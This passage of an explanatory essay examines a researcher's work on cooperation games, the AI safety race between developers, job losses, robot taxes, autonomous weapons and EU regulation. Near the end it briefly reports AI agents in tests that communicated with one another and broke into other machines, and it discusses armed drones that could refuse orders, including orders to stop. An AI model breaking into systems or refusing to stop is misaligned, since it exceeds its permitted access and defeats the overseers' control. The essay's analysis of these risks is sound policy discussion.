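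In the prisoner's dilemma, this teaches a cooperator to defect. If the other robot cooperated, the cooperator scored 1 and would have scored 2 by defecting. If the other robot defected, the cooperator scored −1 and would have scored 0 by defecting. A defector that makes the same comparison finds that it would have scored one point less by cooperating, so it keeps defecting.

Pereira and Santos (2019), in *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics*, therefore expected counterfactual thinking to have little effect in the prisoner's dilemma and studied the stag hunt instead. Two hunters can catch a stag together and get 4 points each, or either can catch a hare alone and get 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The best move depends on what the other hunter does. A hunter who caught a hare while the other waited for the stag will realise that joining in would have earned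 4 points instead of 3.

The paper uses a version for groups of six, taken from a population of 50. Each member can contribute 1 point to a common pot. If at least three contribute, the pot is multiplied by 5.5 and all six share it equally, including those who contributed nothing. If fewer than three contribute, the points are lost.

A member who contributes nothing in a group with two contributors scores 0. If it had contributed one point, the three contributions would have returned 2.75 points to each member, leaving it 1.75 ahead, so it has a strong reason to contribute next time. If three others had already contributed, adding its own point would have returned only about 0.92 to it, so it would do slightly better by free-riding. The simulated players make this comparison using average payoffs across many possible groups, but the incentive is the same.

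When the players used only social learning, the population spent most of its time with few contributors. With counterfactual thinking, it spent most of its time in a stable mixture of contributors and free-riders. A social learner can copy cooperation only from someone who already cooperates, but a counterfactual thinker can work out for itself that one more contribution would help. Counterfactual thinking also moves the tipping point beyond which cooperation sustains itself. When players used a mixture of the two methods, even a little counterfactual thinking raised cooperation substantially.

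Pereira and Santos suggest that a few machines capable of counterfactual thinking could tip a human population towards cooperation. Their model does not test this directly, because every player uses the same mixture of methods, and they say the idea should be tested in a model with two separate populations. They also acknowledge that the model makes a strong assumption, that players know what another move would have earned. The slides for the Loulé and Guimarães talks report that counterfactual thinking increases cooperation but leave out the most important condition: this result comes from a stag hunt, and the effect is marginal in a prisoner's dilemma.

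### The race to build AI first

Pereira applied the same methods to the companies that make the machines. He told Antunes that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with safety in the AI race, had chosen his project as one of ten from 200 applicants. The project's aim was to find mechanisms that would lead AI companies to make their software safe.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), written with the institute's support, models a race between developers. A safe developer works at speed 1. An unsafe one skips precautions and works at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of a disaster in which it loses everything. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers who finish together share it. The model measures payoffs per unit of time, so winning sooner is worth more.

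In one example, the prize is 10,000 points, a safe developer needs 100 steps to finish the race, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. The table below gives rough average payoffs per step if the risk of disaster is 0.6. It leaves out the cost of precautions and the small income earned during the race.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

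Two safe developers share 100 points per step. An unsafe developer racing a safe one would earn 150 but keep it only 40% of the time, averaging 60. Two unsafe developers share the 150 and keep it at the same rate, so they average 30 each. This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but both do better if both are safe than if neither is.

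Two calculations give the general limits. Measured as a share of the prize per step, two safe developers get 1/2 each and two unsafe ones get (1 − p)s/2 each. Safety is therefore better for the developers as a group when

```
p > 1 − 1/s
```

Which strategy spreads in a large population depends on what each one earns in total against both kinds of rival. For safe work the total is 1/2 + 0, and for unsafe work it is (1 − p)(s + s/2). Safety therefore spreads when

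```
p > 1 − 1/(3s)
```

When s is 1.5, the limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe work spreads and the developers as a group gain from it. Above 0.78, safe work spreads without help. Between the two limits, unsafe work spreads although it leaves the group worse off. Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation only in this range. The range grows with the number of competitors. With five teams, its upper limit rises to 0.94, because it takes only one unsafe team to win the race.

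Near the top of the two-team range, the problem is trust. At a risk of 0.7, a developer facing a safe rival earns 50 by staying safe and 45 by cutting corners. But staying safe could earn nothing if the rival cuts corners, so unsafe work still spreads. This is the stag hunt again, and credible assurances between developers might help more here than at 0.6.

The model's greatest weakness is that "the group" contains only the developers. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which one developer's disaster takes away some or all of its rival's payoff, and the limits for a short race did not change. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race, so their advice to leave low-risk races alone holds only if a disaster harms nobody else. The same objection applies to their finding that regulators should encourage developers to take more risks in some long races, where income along the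 way matters more than the prize.

In 2018 Pereira told Antunes that one possible remedy was for companies to stop sharing information with competitors that neglected safety, or for those competitors to lose access to a fund that everyone had paid into at the start. The 2019 model includes a weaker penalty, in which an unsafe developer sometimes gets caught and loses its income for that step. This penalty makes almost no difference in a short race, because the prize is so much larger than the lost income.

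Stronger penalties did lead to cooperation in a small experiment by another group. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), language-model agents with assigned strategies played a game about sharing a restaurant bill and copied one another over ten rounds. Without explicit values for punishment, defectors had taken over by the second round. When the penalties were stronger, the agents moved to cooperative strategies.

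The race formulas also suggest how severe Pereira's exclusion would have to be. If losing shared information cut an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 1.2, the upper limit of the middle range would fall from 0.78 to 0.72, so safety would now spread at a risk of 0.75. At a risk of 0.6, unsafe work would still spread if the excluded company were even slightly faster than its rivals. The other companies would have to withhold enough information to remove its lead, and they would first have to find out that it was neglecting safety.

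## Work, wealth and the decisions handed to machines

In his talks and interviews, Pereira worries at least as much about people outside the AI companies as about the race between those companies. He means the people whose work machines will do and the people whose lives machines will help make decisions about.

### From cheaper machines to castes

Pereira argues that if a machine does a task more cheaply than a person, employers will use the machine, wages will fall for the people who compete with it, and its owners will keep the savings. In his essay, he worries more about software than about robots, because a company can copy a program anywhere, but every robot needs a body.

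Workers are also training their replacements. Doctors teach programs to read X-rays and interpret test results, and lawyers and economists hand over their knowledge in the same way. Pereira told Antunes that this was like scoring own goals. He expects the remaining work to come in small pieces and imagines an architect waiting for an app to offer three hours' work checking a floor plan against the regulations.

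The result would be a society of castes, which Pereira lists on the Guimarães slides as the robots' owners, the machines' managers, the machines' trainers, and everyone else. By his own argument, the trainers will not keep their place for long. In the *Visão* interview, the upper castes end up using robots to hold the population down, but in the essay, the caste system collapses in a revolt unless a new social contract comes first.

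He is also inconsistent about whether any of this can be avoided. He told Antunes that job losses and wider inequality were inevitable, but in the essay he says they depend on social organisation, ideology and politics. The second view fits better with his proposals. He points out that the achievements of classical Greece depended on slave labour, and that machines could now do such work without wronging anyone, provided everybody shared the wealth. He asks why a company's president should gain most from a product that also depended on universities and the rest of society.

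Pereira's argument is weakest where it moves from cheaper tasks to fewer jobs. A clinic that can read scans at half the cost may scan twice as many patients and keep all its radiologists. Whether employment falls depends on how much more of the service people buy, which Pereira does not estimate.

### The job forecasts

The slides cite a December 2017 McKinsey Global Institute forecast that between 75 and 375 million people, or 3–14% of the world's workforce, would have to change their type of work by 2030. Pereira's heading is "Robots and software will steal jobs", but the forecast figures are for people changing occupation rather than being left without work.

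In the essay he reports a much more alarming figure, 15–20% additional unemployment by 2030 from AI alone. He attributes it to several organisations, including McKinsey and the OECD. But McKinsey counted changes of occupation, and the OECD brief he lists in *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery* deals with jobs at risk of automation. Neither is a forecast of unemployment.

An increase on that scale looks unlikely with about four years left. Portugal's entire unemployment rate was about 6% in 2025. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. But their records ended in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

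Young people may be the first to lose out. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford examined American payroll records and found that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady. This could be an early sign of what Pereira predicts, though the researchers could not rule out every other cause.

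Portuguese commentators disagree about how AI will affect jobs. Rocha (2026), in *Chegou o terramoto do desemprego da IA*, describes a healthy, growing company that concludes it needs fewer people to do the same work or more. Santa Clara (2026), in *A IA vai tirar-me o emprego?*, writes about jobs that do not yet have a name and the generation that will have to invent them. There is some historical evidence for his view. The American economist David Autor and his colleagues found that about 60% of workers in the United States in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But they also found that automation had destroyed demand for labour faster in recent decades, while the creation of new work had not sped up to match.

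Even if enough new jobs appear, the owners could still take most of the gains. This part of Pereira's argument depends least on the job forecasts. The economist Luís Tavares Bravo (2026) makes the same point without predicting mass unemployment. In *Inteligência artificial exige um novo contrato social*, he sees the deeper risk as productivity gains going to a limited share of companies and workers.

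### Making software pay the tax

Pereira proposes taxing robots and software because he thinks a machine that replaces a worker should also replace the worker's taxes. In the essay, he explains that his own work helped pay for other people's pensions, the national health service and the government, all of which would still need funding if a machine did that work.

Suppose a Portuguese firm employs ten people at 23,000 euros a year each. Employer and employee together pay social security contributions of 34.75%, or about 8,000 euros per worker. If the firm replaced six workers with software, it would owe about 6 × 8,000 = 48,000 euros a year under Pereira's tax, so the state would collect the same amount as before.

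The tax would probably not save the jobs. Including the employer's contributions, each job costs the firm about 28,500 euros. If the software costs 10,000 euros per job, the firm saves 18,500 before the tax and 10,500 after it. The firm would still replace all six people and keep about 63,000 euros a year, more than the state receives.

Meanwhile, the state would have six more people to support. In Jornal de Negócios' *Despedimentos provocados pela IA podem gerar uma "emergência social"* (2026), a former vice-president of Portugal's Social Security Institute warns that a wave of AI layoffs would leave the system with fewer contributors and more claimants. Pereira's tax addresses the loss of contributions but not the increase in claimants. It also does little to share the gains, which is what he most wants from a new social contract.

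A bigger flaw is that the tax misses a new competitor that does the same work with the same software but has never hired anyone. It has replaced nobody, so it owes nothing and can undercut the first firm by 48,000 euros a year. The first firm could even dismiss its staff, close, and buy the service from the newcomer. If companies mostly cut jobs by not hiring young people, as the American figures suggest they might, there will often be no former employee on whom to base the tax.

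A tax on profits would apply to both firms. If each made 200,000 euros in profit, an extra 12% would raise 24,000 from each, or 48,000 in total. But a profitable firm that had automated nothing would also pay it, and companies can move profits abroad.

Economists have made a more limited case for taxing robots. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sérgio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded that a government should tax them while some people in routine jobs are still too far into their careers to change occupation. Once those workers retire, the best rate in the model is zero, because younger people can choose other work from the start. Opponents argue that a robot tax discourages investment and puts a country at a disadvantage to those without one. The European Parliament rejected such a tax in 2017.

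Other Portuguese proposals avoid having to count replaced workers. A study published by the trade union confederation UGT proposes a tax on communication between connected devices. Governments might find that easier to measure, but the tax would also apply to devices that replaced no one, such as smart electricity meters. In O Cidadão's *Professor de economia Luís Cabral defende que Segurança Social não deve ser financiada pelo trabalho*, the economist Luís Cabral suggests paying for social security from VAT, inheritance or property taxes. This would make people cheaper to employ instead of making machines more expensive, as Pereira's tax would. It would also raise money from firms that never hired anyone, provided they sold something or owned property.

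### Weapons and liability

Pereira is most concerned about delegating decisions to machines that can kill. In April 2018 he was one of 56 academics who called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that was working with an arms manufacturer on autonomous weapons. They dropped the boycott within days, after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop weapons without meaningful human control.

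He gave Antunes two reasons for the campaign: nobody has a technique for certifying that a machine will behave morally, and drones are far easier to obtain than nuclear weapons. A drone could carry an explosive through a window without anyone knowing who had sent it. In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery* he adds that swarms are harder to predict than single machines, because their behaviour emerges from many interactions. He imagines drones on a border driving migrants away from wells and good roads.

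Pereira wants machines that can refuse immoral orders. Such a drone would help if a soldier ordered it to attack civilians, but a drone with faulty morals could also refuse a proper order, including an order to stop. Until someone can certify such software, his proposal cannot replace human control of weapons. The boycott was more practical because it relied on people, rather than machines, to refuse.

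Liability is unsettled too. If two driverless cars collide, Pereira asks, is the car to blame, or the manufacturer, the owner or the state? He thinks the authority that let the cars onto the road should share the responsibility if its tests were not thorough enough.

A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective driverless car without proving negligence. Pereira wanted the authority that approved the car to be liable, but the directive does not provide for this. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

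### Simple machines and the pause letter

On one of the Guimarães slides, Pereira asks whether machines will finally overcome us and answers, "That is not the problem now... It only distracts us!" He is more concerned about the power people give to simple programs. He argues that people trust these programs too readily because sellers call them intelligent.

Two years later he signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development because of the risk to humanity. In a June 2023 interview with *Ensino Magazine*, he discussed the letter and said that AI cannot be stopped. Signing it was compatible with that view, since a pause only delays the technology and might give governments time to write rules. His slide had only denied that machines overtaking people was the problem "now", but he had still come to take seriously a danger he had recently called a distraction.

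Pereira was already concerned about haste in 2019, when he, Han and Lenaerts warned in Expresso that the public might reject AI altogether if competitors in the AI race neglected ethics and safety.

Two details in the 2023 interview need correcting. As Nakagawa (2023) quotes the letter, its signatories asked laboratories to stop training only systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months. According to Macau Daily Times' *Musk, scientists call for halt to AI race sparked by ChatGPT* (2023), they were responding to OpenAI's recent release of that model. The laboratories did not pause. Nakagawa also reports that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter understated the danger and wanted everything shut down.

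The other correction is that the software in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes was not AI. It was a small flight-control routine that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both crashes it did this when it should not have, and the pilots could not counter it. Pereira had used the case accurately in his essay, where he complained that the American aviation regulator had delegated safety checks to Boeing. The crashes support his warning about simple machines rather well, because the routine was dangerous even though it was not intelligent.

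### European rules and public purchasing

Around 2020 Pereira thought Europe was relying on voluntary recommendations, with private auditors to inspect companies. He expected the auditors to have an interest in pleasing the companies that paid them, as in the 2008 financial crisis. In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery* he called for an independent public body that would report to the president of the parliament and be outside the control of the government of the day.

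His description is now out of date, because the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has binding rules and fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act bans social scoring, which Pereira had described to Antunes as already happening in China. It also bans predicting from a profile alone that a person will commit a crime. Companies have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and Pereira had called it immoral for a program to pass itself off as human.

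The Act places strict duties on "high-risk" uses, including hiring, university admissions and help for judges, and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to delay them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

His complaint about inspection still has some merit. For most high-risk uses, the company that makes the system checks its own compliance. Where the Act requires an outside assessment, the assessor may be a private firm that the manufacturer pays. Public authorities can investigate, but mostly once a product is on sale. The Act also exempts military systems, so it does not cover the weapons he fears most.

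Governments can influence AI by buying it as well as by regulating it. In *Inteligência Artificial Ética na Administração Pública*, Pereira (2023) recommends writing ethical requirements into public contracts, so that companies must meet them to win the work. He expects the same standards to then spread through the private sector. A ministry could add such requirements without waiting for new legislation, although one that buys AI mainly to save money may not want to pay for the safer product.

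### Arlindo Oliveira's more favourable view

Arlindo Oliveira, a computer scientist and former president of the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, is more optimistic. In Mais Educativa's *Arlindo Oliveira* (2024), he said that technology was not moving too fast to control and that people's control over AI was, for the moment, "total" (translated). If that changed, he expected legislation to deal with it, whereas Pereira thinks lawmakers are already far behind.

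Oliveira and Pereira do agree on some points. Oliveira also names disinformation, loss of privacy and disruption to jobs as real risks, and he wants regulation that protects human rights without blocking the technology. He expects machines to take over repetitive tasks such as answering customers and writing minutes, while creative occupations survive. He worries most that employers will demand new skills faster than anyone can train people in them. Pereira expects software to reach creative work as well, and he thinks retraining would not settle who owns the machines.

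Oliveira and Pereira differ most over particular uses of AI. Oliveira's list of AI's potential benefits includes ranking candidates for jobs and university places, self-driving cars, weapons and marketing. Pereira gives several of these as examples of what people should not yet hand over to machines.

By September 2026 Oliveira was more cautious. RTP's *Investigador português admite riscos conceptuais da IA e apela à regulamentação* (2026) reports his response to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Oliveira said Coxon's opinion was one of a wide range, and that there was no "zero risk" (translated). He also discussed incidents in which AI agents had communicated with one another and broken into other machines. He thought these had not been wholly outside human control, because people had put the agents in that environment to test them.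 That distinction is fair, but the incidents also show how such agents might behave outside a test.

### Critical thinking and the three-source rule

In the 2023 interview Pereira also worried that people who rely on AI will think less critically, and he advised comparing at least three sources. Universities now have to deal with this reliance on AI. In October 2026 Oliveira warned that AI platforms already convey all the knowledge that universities teach (Martins, 2026, *Tudo o que aprendem na universidade podem aprender com a IA*). Patrícia Pereira da Silva, vice-rector of the University of Coimbra, warned that people may learn to use these tools without learning when to distrust them (Laranjeira, 2026, *Estamos a usar IA para pensar melhor ou para deixar de pensar?*).

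The best evidence suggests that the harm depends on how students use AI. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam where nobody could use it. Another group used a version that gave hints teachers had designed and withheld the answers. They did far better in practice than students without a chatbot, and about as well in the exam.

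Adults report something similar. In a 2025 survey of 319 people who used AI at work, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues found that those with more confidence in the AI said they thought less critically about its answers, while those with more confidence in their own abilities said they thought more critically. The survey relied on self-reports, so it is weaker evidence than the Turkish experiment.

Pereira's three-source rule gives students a reason to keep judging for themselves, but it works only if the sources are independent. Suppose each of three sources is wrong about a fact one time in ten. All three would be wrong together only once in a thousand times if their mistakes were independent, but one time in ten if two of them had copied the third. In the second case, checking all three would be no better than checking one. Three chatbots may have learned from the same web pages, so a student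 who asks all of them still has to find out where the claim came from.
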